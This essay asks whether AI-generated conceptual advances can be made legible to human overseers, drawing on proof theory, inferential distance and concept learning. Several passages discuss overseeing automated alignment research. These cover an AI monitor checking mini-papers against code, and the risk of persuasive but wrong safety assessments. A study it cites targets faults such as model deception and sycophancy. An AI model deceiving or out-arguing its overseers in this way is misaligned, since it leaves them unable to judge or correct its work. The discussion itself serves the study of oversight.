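# Can genuine conceptual advances by AI always be made legible to human overseers?

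## What it means for an advance to be legible

AI systems now write proofs, run experiments and produce arguments about the safety of other AI systems. An *overseer* is a person or body that must decide whether to accept or act on an AI's output, such as a journal referee, a regulator, or the safety team of a company about to release a model. Some of this output consists of new facts, like the boiling point of a newly made liquid. Some of it may be a *conceptual advance*, meaning a correct new idea, distinction or framework that changes how people understand a problem. The distinction between heat and temperature was a conceptual advance because it changed how people interpreted thermometer readings. It is an open question whether an AI could always explain such an advance well enough for its overseers to judge it, and the answer depends largely on what an explanation has to achieve.

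Someone from the tenth century who wanted to cool a house would have decent ideas, such as building it somewhere colder or leading a stream through the living room. But if they were given the exact blueprint of an air conditioner, they would have no reason to expect it to cool anything until someone explained how the pressure of a gas affects its temperature and how electricity can drive a compressor. Being cleverer would not help them much, because they don't know the relevant physics.

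Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability*, an entry in an online encyclopedia that covers AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), moves the observer to the eleventh century and uses the story to define a property of agents. An agent is cognitively uncontainable if people cannot foresee what it will do, as spectators could not foresee the moves of the chess computer Deep Blue without playing as well as it did. It is *strongly* cognitively uncontainable if it knows facts that people do not, and can use those facts to devise strategies that people "wouldn't be able to recognize in advance as successful". The property depends on the domain as well as the agent, so no agent is strongly uncontainable at a game as simple as tic-tac-toe.

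In Arbital's version, the observer sees a sketch of the machine "without running the air conditioner or explaining how it worked". The observer would feel cold air within minutes if the machine were switched on, and would begin to understand the sketch after learning the physics. The example therefore shows that a correct design can be opaque to an intelligent person who sees only the design, but it gives no reason to think that the person could never learn why it works.

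### Checkable, understood and legible

If someone does switch the machine on, the observer has excellent evidence that it works but no idea why. If a teacher instead breaks the design into small claims, such as that squeezing a gas warms it and that an evaporating liquid takes up heat, the observer could confirm each one with a pump and a wet cloth and still not see how they combine to cool a bedroom. An observer who follows the whole argument sees that the machine carries heat from indoors to outdoors and that each part helps it do so. Being able to use the idea is a further step. An observer who can do that could work out, unprompted, that an air conditioner with both ends in the same room would warm it, and might go on to invent the refrigerator.

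People often settle for evidence that something works without fully knowing how. Heidari and Mohseni (2026) note in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* that doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without a complete account of its mechanism, and still use lithium without one. Heidari and Mohseni call a finding *verified* when a scientific community has checked it by methods it accepts, and *understood* only when members of that community can also explain, defend and contest it.

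Mathematicians have long distinguished between checking the steps of a proof and following its argument. Henri Poincaré wrote that most mathematicians want to know not only that every syllogism in a proof is correct, but also "why they are linked together in one order rather than in another". Hamami and Morris (2023), in *Understanding in Mathematics*, start from this remark and propose that a reader understands a proof once she has rebuilt the plan behind it. This means recovering how the author broke the main goal into smaller goals and being able to reproduce the reasoning behind each choice.

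One of their illustrations is a proof that n² + 3n is even for every whole number n. If n is even, write it as 2k, and the sum becomes 2(2k² + 3k). If n is odd, write it as 2k + 1, and the sum becomes 2(2k² + 5k + 2). Either way, the result is twice a whole number. A pupil can check this algebra line by line without knowing why the proof splits the numbers into even and odd. A pupil who sees why can try the same plan on n² + 5n, where it works, and on n² + 4n, where the odd case fails.

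A claim is *checkable* if some reliable procedure, such as a clinical trial or a computer program that verifies each step of a formal proof, can confirm it, whether or not anyone grasps why it is correct. People have *understood* an advance when they can say why it holds and use it on new cases. An advance is *legible* to an overseer if someone can explain it so that this overseer, with a given amount of time and training, can judge on the merits whether it is right. Legibility requires more than checkability, because an overseer can accept the result of a trusted procedure without judging the claim on its merits. It requires somewhat less than understanding, just as an appeal judge can see that a lower court's opinion is sound even if she could not have written it.

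This is close to the usage of Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, an OpenAI study of language models that solve grade-school mathematics problems. They call reasoning legible when it is "clear and easy to check", and they measured it by how accurately people short of time could tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. Their formal version pairs a prover, which writes solutions, with a verifier, which scores them. It has two conditions:

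- *Completeness*: on every problem, the helpful prover's solution is correct and the verifier gives it a score of 1.
- *Soundness*: whenever any prover from the same family of models offers an incorrect solution, the verifier gives it a score of 0.

Neither people nor language models meet these conditions perfectly, so the study used approximate versions. Soundness is easy to forget when discussing explanations. If an overseer accepts a correct argument but would have accepted a polished argument for something false just as readily, the explanation has not made the advance legible. The overseer also can't settle this by introspection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) reports the philosopher Henk de Regt's argument that the feeling of understanding is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding, and conspiracy theories often give people that feeling without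 real understanding.

Legibility in this sense concerns what an AI produces. How the AI arrived at it is a separate matter, which researchers study under the names of interpretability and explainability. A model could give a perfectly legible proof that it found by a process nobody can reconstruct. (Some writers on AI safety also call a *problem* legible when company leaders and policymakers readily see that it is one, which is a different sense of the word.)

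Under this definition, whether an advance is legible depends on who the overseer is and how much time they have. A proof in number theory may be legible to a specialist in an afternoon and to a physicist only after a year of study. The time an overseer can spend and the date by which they must decide are separate constraints. An agency might have ten reviewers who can each spend six months on an advance, but be unable to use that time if the company releases its model in three weeks. The overseer may also be a group. Heidari and Mohseni allow that a community can understand something no single member fully grasps, provided that the understanding is spread across people who can together check and contest it.

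### Four readings of "cannot be made legible"

Someone who says that an AI's advance cannot be made legible to humans might mean any of four things. Running roughly from weak to strong, they are:

1. Not at once: the explanation that came with the advance fails, though a better or longer one might succeed.
2. Not in the overseer's present vocabulary: nobody can state the advance properly until the overseer has acquired new concepts.
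3. Not within the time available: the overseer could come to judge it, but only after the decision is due.
4. Not to any human ever: no amount of teaching would suffice for anyone.

Failures of the "not at once" kind are common and are weak evidence about the limits of explanation. When Kirchner and colleagues trained a model only to reach correct answers, its solutions were very unlike human ones, and people short of time struggled to evaluate them, even though the problems were grade-school mathematics. A follow-up, *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026), uses one model to solve the problem and trains a second, a translator, to turn the finished solution into a form that a weaker verifier can check.

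The tenth-century observer illustrates a lack of vocabulary. Showing that an AI's idea is in the same position would require showing that the overseer's existing terms cannot express it. The natural remedy would be to teach the overseer new ones, and judging whether that could be done in time requires an estimate of the hours needed and a deadline. New vocabulary may take only an afternoon to learn, and material that needs no new vocabulary can still overwhelm its readers. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026) reports that OpenAI released 719 AI-generated mathematics manuscripts in a single repository in October 2026. A referee who spent one week on each would need almost fourteen years, even if every manuscript were very clear.

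Failed explanations, however many, do not show that no human could ever understand an AI's advance, because that is a claim about the limits of human minds. A chimpanzee can enjoy the cold air from an air conditioner, but no lecture on pressure and temperature will get through to it. To argue that people are in the same position with some AI's ideas, one needs a reason to think that human understanding has a limit and that those ideas lie beyond it.

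Writers on the subject often offer evidence for one of these readings in support of another. A recent statement of the worry comes from the computational biologist Matthew Carter, in *The Legibility Problem* (2026), who fears that AI-generated scientific knowledge may become "incompatible with human understanding". That sounds like the strongest reading. The essay's evidence is more mixed:

- Chess engines choose moves that grandmasters cannot fully account for. But players also study the engines' lines, and Carter notes that today's best are stronger than any earlier generation, so something is getting across.
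- Metformin has treated diabetes for decades although its mechanism remains partly unknown. Here nobody has a full explanation to give, which makes it a case of a checkable result that people have not understood. No explanation has failed to reach its audience.
- Scientific revolutions, as the philosopher Thomas Kuhn described them, replace the concepts of a whole field. This bears on vocabulary, and human scientists did eventually learn the new concepts.
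- AI research communities might develop ideas faster than people can track them. This bears on time.

None of it shows that an idea could be permanently out of human reach. If one were, Carter's proposed "translation layer" between human and AI science would be of little use. Carter also claims that people cannot deploy discoveries they cannot interpret, which is hard to reconcile with the history of metformin. That drug came into use because a long record of experiments and trials showed that it worked. Carter does say that legibility is a matter of degree, and makes a reasonable case that explanation will lag behind discovery. That lag is a serious practical problem, but it is different from permanent incomprehension.

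*The Industrialization of Research* (2026) makes the same shift within a few lines. It says there may be accurate models that "no human mind can truly comprehend", then suggests that people might need AI to explain such theories to them. If the AI's explanations succeeded, people would be able to comprehend the theories after all.

### Why overseers face the question now

AI agents already do alignment research. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 search for training methods that reduce ten known faults of language models, including deception and sycophancy (caving to a user's beliefs). Experienced researchers submitted ideas for seven of the ten, and the agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven. The comparison favors the agents, because the humans could not revise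 their ideas and the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts.

The agents produced far more methods than a person could inspect by rerunning them. Chen and colleagues therefore required a readable "mini-paper" for each, written before training, that sets out the method's motivation, objective and data. An AI monitor compares the mini-paper with the code and rejects the method if the two differ materially. This resembles a *legibility requirement*, the rule that nobody accepts or acts on an AI's claim until it is legible to human overseers, but it is weaker because no human has to read the mini-paper before the method gets its score. Chen and colleagues used benchmarks to select the winning methods, and they chose the study's ten faults partly because benchmarks for them existed.

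Much of alignment research lacks clear criteria for success. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, adopts alignment researcher Jan Leike's distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks. A *crisp task*, such as proving a mathematical result, has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on whether an answer meets them. A *fuzzy task*, such as working out what a research paper implies, lacks such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the answer. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge. For example, anyone can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, even if they can't write down the rule they are using. Fuzzy tasks are difficult when human judgement is systematically flawed, because the overseer then has neither an answer key nor a reliable intuition.

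Alignment researchers often cannot directly test what they want to measure. Researchers who want a more capable model can train it, score it on a benchmark and try again, but they cannot safely give an advanced model the chance to do serious harm to see whether it would. Alignment researchers therefore study stand-ins, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and must judge how much these reveal about the system they care about. Bowkis and colleagues argue that automated research could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments even if no AI sets out to deceive anyone. They expect AI-written assessments to drift over time towards concepts and structures unfamiliar to human readers.

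*Can we safely automate alignment research?* (Joe Carlsmith, 2025) describes a similar difficulty. Much alignment research is empirical and resembles normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating. Some of it is conceptual, and evaluators have to fall back on "just thinking about it", as in philosophy, where Carlsmith finds humanity's record of reaching agreement much weaker. A new framework for deciding whether an AI system is safe would be conceptual work. Unlike the tenth-century householder, the overseer can't switch the machine on first to see whether it works, because that would mean releasing the system. If the framework is wrong, the harm may come before anyone has found the mistake.

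## Inferential distance: when the explanation is very long

An explanation can fail simply because the inferential distance is too great. *Inferential distance* is the number of steps and concepts between what a listener already accepts and the claim to be explained, so it depends on the listener as much as on the claim. An example from LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning, is explaining evolution to a physicist who has never heard of it. The physicist already knows what evidence is and why scientists prefer simple explanations, so the conversation can go straight to the evidence for evolution. Someone with no background in science would first have to learn what counts as evidence and why some kinds are better than others, which is a lot for one conversation.

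Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), in *Expecting Short Inferential Distances*, argued that people routinely underestimate inferential distance, and offered an evolutionary reason. Early humans lived in bands of at most 200 people and had no writing, so almost all knowledge was shared. Someone who found a new oasis had to tell the others where it was, but not what an oasis was or why they might want to drink from it. An explanation required at most one new concept. In such a band, anyone who made a claim without obvious support was probably a liar or a fool. Yudkowsky thinks people still listen this way, although a modern science may reach conclusions a hundred steps from common knowledge.

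The explainer and the listener then misread each other. A biologist tells a stranger that evolution is the simplest explanation for the variety of living things. She considers this nearly decisive, because she has absorbed a long history in which simple theories won. The stranger finds it only mildly interesting. He decides that she is too attached to her own ideas, and she decides that he is stupid. Yudkowsky observes that explainers tend to go back one step when they need to go back several. Warning the listener that he is a dozen steps behind doesn't help, because he will find it condescending.

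Yudkowsky does not test the evolutionary story, but the claim about explanations could be true even if that story is wrong. He also mentions two ordinary causes: people overestimate how obvious their meaning is to others, and they imagine other minds as slightly altered copies of their own.

An overseer can mistake a claim that takes a long explanation for a false one. Suppose an AI gives a correct argument that another system is safe, and the argument depends on a dozen results that the overseer has never met. On first reading, the central claim will seem unsupported, as a false claim would. That impression is therefore weak evidence against the claim, but ignoring it would be dangerous too. The first reader to comment on Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that people who accept distant claims on trust cannot tell the true ones from "humbug". An overseer needs some way to follow the whole argument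 without taking the AI's word for it.

### Checking one step at a time

An AI can be more patient than Yudkowsky's biologist. It can go back as many steps as the overseer likes and write all of them out. This suggests an argument for optimism:

1. Every valid argument divides into small steps.
2. An overseer can check each small step.
3. Therefore, an overseer can check every valid argument.

The first premise is true of formal proofs. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) describes how Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, compares each step with a small set of logical rules and rejects the proof if any step breaks them. The premise is less certain for arguments about safety. Judging whether a set of tests resembles real use closely enough requires considering the evidence as a whole, and dividing the question into smaller claims may only move that judgement to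 another part of the argument.

Even if both premises are true, the conclusion doesn't necessarily follow. An overseer who can check any single step may still be unable to check the whole argument, depending on how errors accumulate across the steps and how long they take to check in total.

If an overseer judges each step of an argument correctly with probability 0.99, and errors on different steps are independent, the chance of judging all the steps of a 100-step argument correctly is 0.99^100, or about 37%. An overseer who rejects any argument with a step that looks wrong will therefore reject about 63% of sound arguments of this length. Yudkowsky's listeners make the same mistake, but here a small error rate on each step is enough to produce it, without any psychological cause. If an argument contains exactly one bad step, the overseer still has a 99% chance of catching that step, however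 many good steps surround it.

A second check removes most of this risk. If two people judge each step independently and always settle their disagreements correctly, they get a step wrong only when both make the same mistake, which happens once in 10,000 steps. The chance of getting all 100 steps right rises to about 99%. The number of checks needed per step also grows slowly with the argument's length. Four independent checks per step give the same 99% for an argument of a million steps. At a minute per check, that is about 33 working years for one person, a lot of work but one a large organization could manage.

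This calculation depends heavily on the checks being independent. Suppose one step in 1,000 misleads every checker in the same way, because they all learned from the same textbooks or are copies of the same AI model. Then rechecking cannot raise the chance of getting a 100-step argument entirely right above about 90%, or a 1,000-step argument above about 37%. Adding one checker with different training would help more than adding several who are misled by the same steps.

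Rechecking also cannot remove uncertainty in the argument itself. A step in a mathematical proof is either right or wrong, but a step in an empirical argument might be only probably true. If an argument has 100 independent steps, each with a 99% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is only 37%, even if every checker agrees on the 99% figure.

Software such as Lean very rarely makes errors when checking formal proofs. But even flawless checking doesn't reveal the plan of a proof, as the example of n² + 3n showed, or establish that the formal statement matches the claim people care about. For example, Aryal cites a comparison of OpenAI's paper on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, with the formal results behind it. One estimate in the paper calls for four additional derivatives, but the formal result cited for it uses five.

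The optimist's argument also treats the number of steps as fixed. In fact it depends on which concepts the checker is willing to use.

### Refusing a new concept

A definition gives a short name to a long description. A reader who refuses to learn the name can still follow the argument if the writer replaces the name with the full description wherever it occurs. If that description contains other unfamiliar names, the writer must replace those too, until only words the reader already accepts remain.

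Ordinary numerals work this way. *Compression is all you need* (Aksenov, Bodnia et al., 2026) treats place notation as the original example, in which "10" abbreviates ten ones and "100" abbreviates ten tens. Writing a million for a reader who accepted only the symbol for one would take a million strokes.

The growth is easiest to see in a series of definitions that each use the previous term twice. The first definition uses a familiar word twice. Written out in full, the second contains that word 4 times, the third 8 times, and the thirtieth 2³⁰ times, or 1,073,741,824. The thirty definitions would fit on a page, but reading the last one in full, at one occurrence of the word per second, would take 34 years without sleep.

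A sensible reader who refuses the definition would still notice that the second half of the text repeats the first, and would write "same again" in the margin rather than read the passage twice. That mark is a name for the repeated passage, so she has adopted the definition after all. Aryal measures proofs that are too large to write out in a similar way, using a program that stores each distinct part once and counts how often it would appear.

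Thirty levels is deep for mathematics, but not absurdly deep. *The Network Structure of Mathlib* (2026) reports that ordinary definitions in Mathlib, the main library of mathematics written for Lean, have a median depth of 7 and a maximum of 60, with nine in ten below 23. Aksenov and colleagues used a broader measure, which also counts the earlier theorems that each proof relies on, and found chains of about 300 levels. The fully expanded length of entries roughly doubled with each level, while their length as written stayed nearly flat, with a median of roughly 50 to 120 words and symbols whatever the depth. The entry that is longest when expanded, a result in algebraic geometry, would take about 10¹⁰⁴ basic symbols, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

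Some arguments might be impossible to shorten this way. Aksenov and colleagues also study a toy model in which arguments are strings of symbols whose order matters. They prove that even a fairly large set of definitions shortens most long strings by no more than a constant factor. They propose that human mathematics is a small, unusually compressible part of all provable mathematics. If so, an AI could find correct proofs that no concept would make short. Such a proof would be more like an enormous calculation than a conceptual advance, and people could have a computer check it.

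### Proofs without lemmas

Logicians have proved that doing without ideas can make a proof far more than twice as long. One group of results concerns lemmas, the intermediate claims that a proof establishes and then uses. The formal rule for using a lemma, called *cut*, allows one to conclude C from a proof of A and a proof of C that assumes A. In the 1930s Gerhard Gentzen proved the *cut-elimination* theorem, which states that any proof in standard systems of pure logic can be turned into one that never uses this rule. Carbone and Semmes, in *Making proofs without Modus Ponens*, phrase the result for mathematicians as "You can make proofs without lemmas."

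Every formula in a proof without cuts is already part of the statement to be proved, apart from particular values substituted for variables. A cautious overseer might find this very attractive, because the reader never has to deal with an idea from outside the theorem.

Removing lemmas can make a proof much longer, because each lemma's proof has to be copied into every place that uses it. A lemma used once adds no length. If a lemma is used ten times, its proof is copied ten times, and if that proof uses another lemma ten times, the second lemma's proof is copied a hundred times. Some lemmas are conditional, of the form "if A, then B", and copying them can create new cuts that also have to be removed.

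The pigeonhole principle is a simple case. If someone puts n + 1 balls into n boxes, some box must hold at least two. One can state this for any given n in propositional logic, which has "and", "or" and "not" but no way to say "all" or "some". Carbone and Semmes report that the length of the shortest proofs grows exponentially with n without lemmas, but no faster than some fixed power of n with them.

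Adding "all" and "some" to the language makes the gap far larger. Richard Statman in 1979 and Vladimir Orevkov in 1982 found sequences of statements whose proofs become vastly larger without lemmas. *Unsound Inferences Make Proofs Shorter* (2016) gives the exact form of Statman's result. With lemmas, the size of the proof of the i-th statement grows no faster than a fixed power of i. Without lemmas, no *elementary* function of i bounds the size of even the smallest proof. This means the proofs eventually outgrow any tower of exponentials of fixed height, whether it is 2 to the power of 2 to the power of i or a tower a million levels high.

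Mathematicians rarely meet anything like these worst cases. Aryal compared about 143,000 proofs from Mathlib with about 26,000 written by OpenAI's AI, along with some smaller collections. Removing the intermediate claims made some Mathlib proofs between 2³⁰⁰ and 2⁴⁵⁰ times longer. But in every collection, the authors' own intermediate claims could have halved the length of at most 2.3% of the proofs. Most of these claims appear only once after the author proves them, so they organize a proof without shortening it.

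Aryal's result is compatible with the enormous expansions that Aksenov and colleagues found, because Aryal removed only the claims made inside each proof and kept the library's definitions and theorems, which Aksenov and colleagues also expanded. It seems that a reader who knows a field's shared concepts can usually follow an argument without its internal lemmas, while a reader who lacks those concepts has almost no chance. An AI that invents a new framework puts its overseers in the second position, because nobody else knows the framework's concepts yet.

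Some of the length of AI-written arguments also comes from poor organization. Aryal found that 40% of the OpenAI proofs were longer with their intermediate claims than they would have been without them, compared with 13% in Mathlib. The AI-written proofs also got only 31% of the possible shortening from naming repeated parts, compared with 73% in Mathlib. The gap was smaller, 55% against 86%, among proofs that did not use automated tools, which tend to insert long repetitive passages. Aryal's measure counts only exact repetition, so it misses the savings from a general lemma that a proof applies to several different cases. Still, an overseer with a very long AI proof has some reason to ask for a better-organized version before concluding that its idea is far from what they already know.

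### Stronger languages and shorter proofs

Sometimes adding a lemma is not enough to shorten a proof, because the idea that would shorten it cannot be expressed in the original language. Kurt Gödel announced a general result of this kind in 1936, now called the *speed-up theorem*. First-order arithmetic can make claims about all numbers. Second-order arithmetic can also make claims about all sets of numbers, third-order arithmetic about all sets of such sets, and so on. Gödel claimed that for any function g that a computer could calculate, however fast it grows, there are infinitely many statements provable at a given level whose shortest proof at that level is longer than g(l), where l is the length of the statement's shortest proof at the next level up. He wrote that moving up a level shortens infinitely many existing proofs "by an extraordinary amount", but he did not publish a proof of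 the theorem. *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs I* (Buss, 1994) gave the first publicly known one, measuring length by the number of steps.

A sentence that refers to itself shows how such a gap arises: "Peano arithmetic has no proof of this sentence with fewer than a googolplex of symbols." Peano arithmetic is the standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, and a googolplex is 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros. If such a proof existed, the sentence would be false, and one could use the proof to derive the sentence's negation, so Peano arithmetic would contradict itself. Therefore, if Peano arithmetic is consistent, no such proof exists and the sentence is true.

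That argument took three sentences. Peano arithmetic can also prove the statement, since one could in principle list every string of fewer than a googolplex symbols and check that none of them proves it. But the shortest proof in Peano arithmetic has at least a googolplex symbols.

The drawback of the short argument is that it assumes Peano arithmetic is consistent, which Gödel had shown Peano arithmetic cannot prove if it is consistent. Unlike a definition that only abbreviates, a stronger system usually requires the reader to accept something new. An overseer offered a short argument in an unfamiliar framework should therefore check whether its new terms are only abbreviations or bring in new assumptions, which would need their own defense.

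### Boolos's curious inference

The philosopher George Boolos gave a much more concrete example in "A Curious Inference" (1987), which Ketland (2005), in *Some more curious inferences*, sets out in full. It has five premises, here read as claims about the positive whole numbers:

- f(n, 1) = 2, for every n.
- f(1, x + 1) = f(1, x) + 2, for every x.
- f(n + 1, x + 1) = f(n, f(n + 1, x)), for every n and x.
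- The number 1 has the property D.
- If x has the property D, so does x + 1.

The conclusion is that f(5, 5) has the property D.

The first three premises define a function f that grows extraordinarily fast. The value of f(1, x) is 2x, f(2, x) is 2 to the power of x, and f(3, x) is a tower of x twos, each the exponent of the one below. The number f(4, 4) is already a tower of 65,536 twos, and f(5, 5) is far larger. It is still easy to see that the conclusion follows, because f always gives a positive whole number and every positive whole number has the property D. This is because 1 has D, and if any number has D, so does the next.

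This reasoning uses the idea of everything that one can reach from 1 by repeatedly adding 1. First-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some" applied to individual things, cannot express that idea. Without it, one has to prove that 2 has the property, then 3, then 4, and so on up to f(5, 5). Boolos estimated that any derivation in a standard first-order system would contain at least f(4, 4) symbols, too many to write down even with a symbol on every atom in the universe. Lemmas would not help. As *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (2026) explains, the lemma needed is about properties in general, so it cannot be stated in first-order logic.

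In second-order logic, which allows statements about all properties, the proof takes less than a page. Call a property *inductive* if 1 has it and if x + 1 has it whenever x does. Let N be the collection of things that have every inductive property. The main step is to show that applying f to two members of N always gives another member of N. Since 5 is in N, so is f(5, 5). D is inductive by the last two premises, so f(5, 5) has it.

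Boolos thought that people's ease in recognizing the inference was strong evidence that their minds do not work like a standard first-order system. Ketland focuses more on how people can know that such inferences are valid, and gives everyday examples. If 100 people in a room each live in exactly one of 99 houses on a street, at least two of them share a house. Ketland estimates that a first-order derivation of this, without mentioning numbers, sets or functions, would probably need more than 100 million symbols. Yet the non-mathematicians Ketland asked already had the concepts that make the argument short, and they found inferences like this one obvious.

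A computer experiment isolates the contribution of the concept. In *Who Finds the Short Proof?*, Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and colleagues (2022) gave Boolos's problem to automated theorem provers, programs that search for proofs. These provers could work with properties as well as individual things, but none could solve the problem unaided. The researchers then supplied two definitions that take only a line or two to write down: "inductive", and another for saying that a value of f belongs to N. With these, a prover called E found a short proof in about 14 seconds, and two others succeeded within four minutes. When the researchers combined the definitions into one, E needed less than half a second. The provers needed no help beyond the definitions and worked out the necessary lemmas themselves.

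Boolos's example satisfies both of the optimist's premises. A first-order derivation exists in the mathematical sense, and a child could check any single step of it. But the whole derivation is too long for anyone to ever produce, so no overseer could check it. An argument that is short when stated with a certain concept can be physically impossible to write out without it. An overseer who insists that an AI explain everything in terms the overseer already uses may be asking for a document that cannot exist. To judge such an argument on its merits, the overseer has to learn the concept. That takes a few minutes in Boolos's case, but people may not be able to learn every concept an AI might need.

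## Concepts that humans do not yet have

People can lack a concept in several ways, and the remedy depends on which. Sometimes they lack only the word. People read one piece of bad news after another on their phones before anyone called it doomscrolling, and a single sentence would have explained the word to them. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, give the example of the Dutch *gezelligheid*, a sense of warmth and coziness, sometimes among friends. English speakers easily understand the idea but need a phrase to express it. If an AI's idea lacks only a name, a longer description will do, provided it isn't astronomically long.

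Other concepts cannot be defined in terms the listener already knows. A physics teacher might define force as whatever accelerates a mass, and mass as whatever resists a force. These definitions are circular, so they teach little to a pupil who knows neither word, but pupils still learn what force and mass are.

There may also be concepts that a person could never acquire, however good the teaching, and only these would make an AI's advance permanently impossible for an overseer to understand. People may be able to learn a concept that nobody can define for them, although the philosopher Jerry Fodor argued for something close to the opposite view.

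### Learning concepts without definitions

Suppose a psychologist invents the word "flurg", shows someone a pile of cards and tells her which ones are flurg. She guesses that it means red and round, finds a red square among the flurg cards, and tries another guess. She could not have made the first guess without already having the concepts *red* and *round*. Fodor thought that all concept learning would have to work like this:

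1. To learn a concept is to form hypotheses about what it applies to and test them.
2. A learner can form hypotheses only from concepts she already has.
3. Therefore, nobody can learn a *primitive* concept, meaning one that does not consist of other concepts.

Fodor also thought that most ordinary words express primitive concepts, since hardly any have satisfactory definitions. It follows that people are born with nearly all their concepts, a view that has had few supporters, as Laurence and Margolis note in *Radical Concept Nativism*. *End of Radical Concept Nativism* (2025) points out that the innate concepts would have to include *hippie*, *floss* and *carburetor*, those for almost all of the English Wiktionary's 1.4 million entries, and those for inventions that nobody has made yet. In 2008 Fodor even argued that nobody can learn a compound concept such as *red and round*, because a learner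 must already have the concept to test a hypothesis that uses it.

Fodor accepted that people come to have new concepts, but he attributed this to biological processes rather than learning. If he was right, an AI could at most activate concepts that its overseers had from birth, and those might not include the ones the AI uses. Margolis and Laurence reply in *Learning Matters* that he failed to show that concept learning is impossible, and that his biological alternative does not work.

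In *Précis of The Origin of Concepts*, the developmental psychologist Susan Carey (2011) offers a detailed account of how people could acquire new primitive concepts without constructing them logically from old ones. She accepts that babies start with a rich stock of concepts, but argues that children's thinking later changes in kind. One process behind these changes is what she calls Quinian bootstrapping, after the philosopher W. V. Quine. The learner first picks up a set of words as *placeholders*, which have little or no meaning of their own, and learns how they relate to one another. The learner then gives the words meaning by matching the whole pattern to things in the world.

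Her main example is counting. Many small children can recite "one, two, three, four, five" like a nursery rhyme, without knowing what the words mean. According to the summary of Carey's account in *How to grow a self*, they usually work out what "one" means between 24 and 30 months, then "two" and "three" over the following months. Eventually they notice that moving one word along the list corresponds to adding one thing to the collection. After that they can work out what "seven" means without being taught it separately.

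Carey thinks that physics pupils do something similar. In a passage quoted in teaching notes from the University of Warwick, she writes that they learn how the terms relate "without being able to define force, mass, or acceleration" in concepts they already have. Equations such as "force equals mass times acceleration" are placeholders until the pupils have used them on enough carts, springs and falling weights.

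Every term in such a network can be new at once. *The effects of testing the relationships among relational concepts* gives an example from statistics. Students can learn that *alpha* and the *critical value* are inversely related before they know what either one is. (Alpha is the rate of false alarms that a researcher will tolerate, and the critical value is the threshold that a result must pass to count as significant.)

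A defender of Fodor can reply to Carey that a child couldn't notice the pattern in the counting list unless she could already think "one more", and so already had the crucial concept. Spelke (2011), in *Quinian bootstrapping or Fodorian combination?*, also doubts Carey's account of how children learn numbers, and suggests that language and symbols help them in other ways. The philosopher Georges Rey challenged Carey's answer to Fodor too, and Carey (2014) defended it.

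An overseer can learn a new concept without knowing how people acquire concepts. Millions of people have learned to use the concept of mass, whether they built it, bootstrapped it or had it from birth. So an overseer may still be able to learn an AI's concept that can't be defined in terms they already have. But the lack of a definition suggests that a written explanation won't be enough and that the overseer will have to work through cases.

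Making decisions at the placeholder stage is also risky. A student who has learned only that alpha and the critical value are inversely related could pass a quiz and still be unable to tell whether a drug trial succeeded. An overseer could likewise become fluent in an AI's new vocabulary before being able to use it to judge anything. A set of terms can also fit together without describing anything real, so at least some of the cases need answers that the overseer can confirm independently.

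### Do AI systems have different concepts?

How often overseers will face this problem depends on how much AI systems' concepts differ from human ones. According to the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, most systems that learn about the world will arrive at the same concepts because of how the world is structured.

*Natural Latents* (2025) gives the idea a mathematical form. Take two samples of water from opposite ends of a well-stirred tank. The temperature of the tank has two special properties:

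- *Mediation*: once someone knows the temperature, examining one sample tells them nothing more about the other.
- *Redundancy*: they can find the temperature from either sample alone.

A quantity with both properties is a *natural latent*. Suppose two agents describe the tank in completely different terms, and each uses a natural latent. The second agent's quantity can be read from either sample, so the two readings always agree. But given the first agent's quantity, the samples are independent, and independent readings can always agree only if just one value is possible. The first agent's quantity therefore determines the second's. The same argument works in reverse, so each agent can translate the other's term.

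This guarantees a translation only where natural latents exist, and the agents still have to discover which words refer to them. *Natural Latents* argues that we should "intuitively expect" AI systems to use such quantities if they have to pass predictions through a narrow channel or reason in ways that don't depend on any single input, but it does not prove that they will.

The *Platonic representation hypothesis*, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, is the more empirical claim that neural networks represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they become more capable, even when some learn from pictures and others from text. One way to test this is to give a set of pictures to an image model and their captions to a language model. Each model turns each item into a list of numbers, or a point in space. If the image model places a photo of a beagle near photos of other dogs, and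 the language model places the beagle caption near captions about other dogs, the two models give that item similar neighbors.

Some of the early evidence was weaker than it looked. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that larger models can appear more similar by chance. On measures that compare the overall arrangement of points, the score expected by chance grows roughly as d/n, where d is the length of the models' lists and n is the number of items, so wider models seem to agree more. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers and two 48-layer models have 2,304, so deeper models have more chances of a lucky match.

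Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, then repeating the whole comparison, including the search for the best layers. They counted agreement as real only where it exceeded what the shuffled data produced. After this correction, the trend towards agreement on overall arrangement largely disappeared. Agreement about neighbors survived, although the distances between neighbors differed from model to model. They concluded that networks converge on "who is near whom", and called this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

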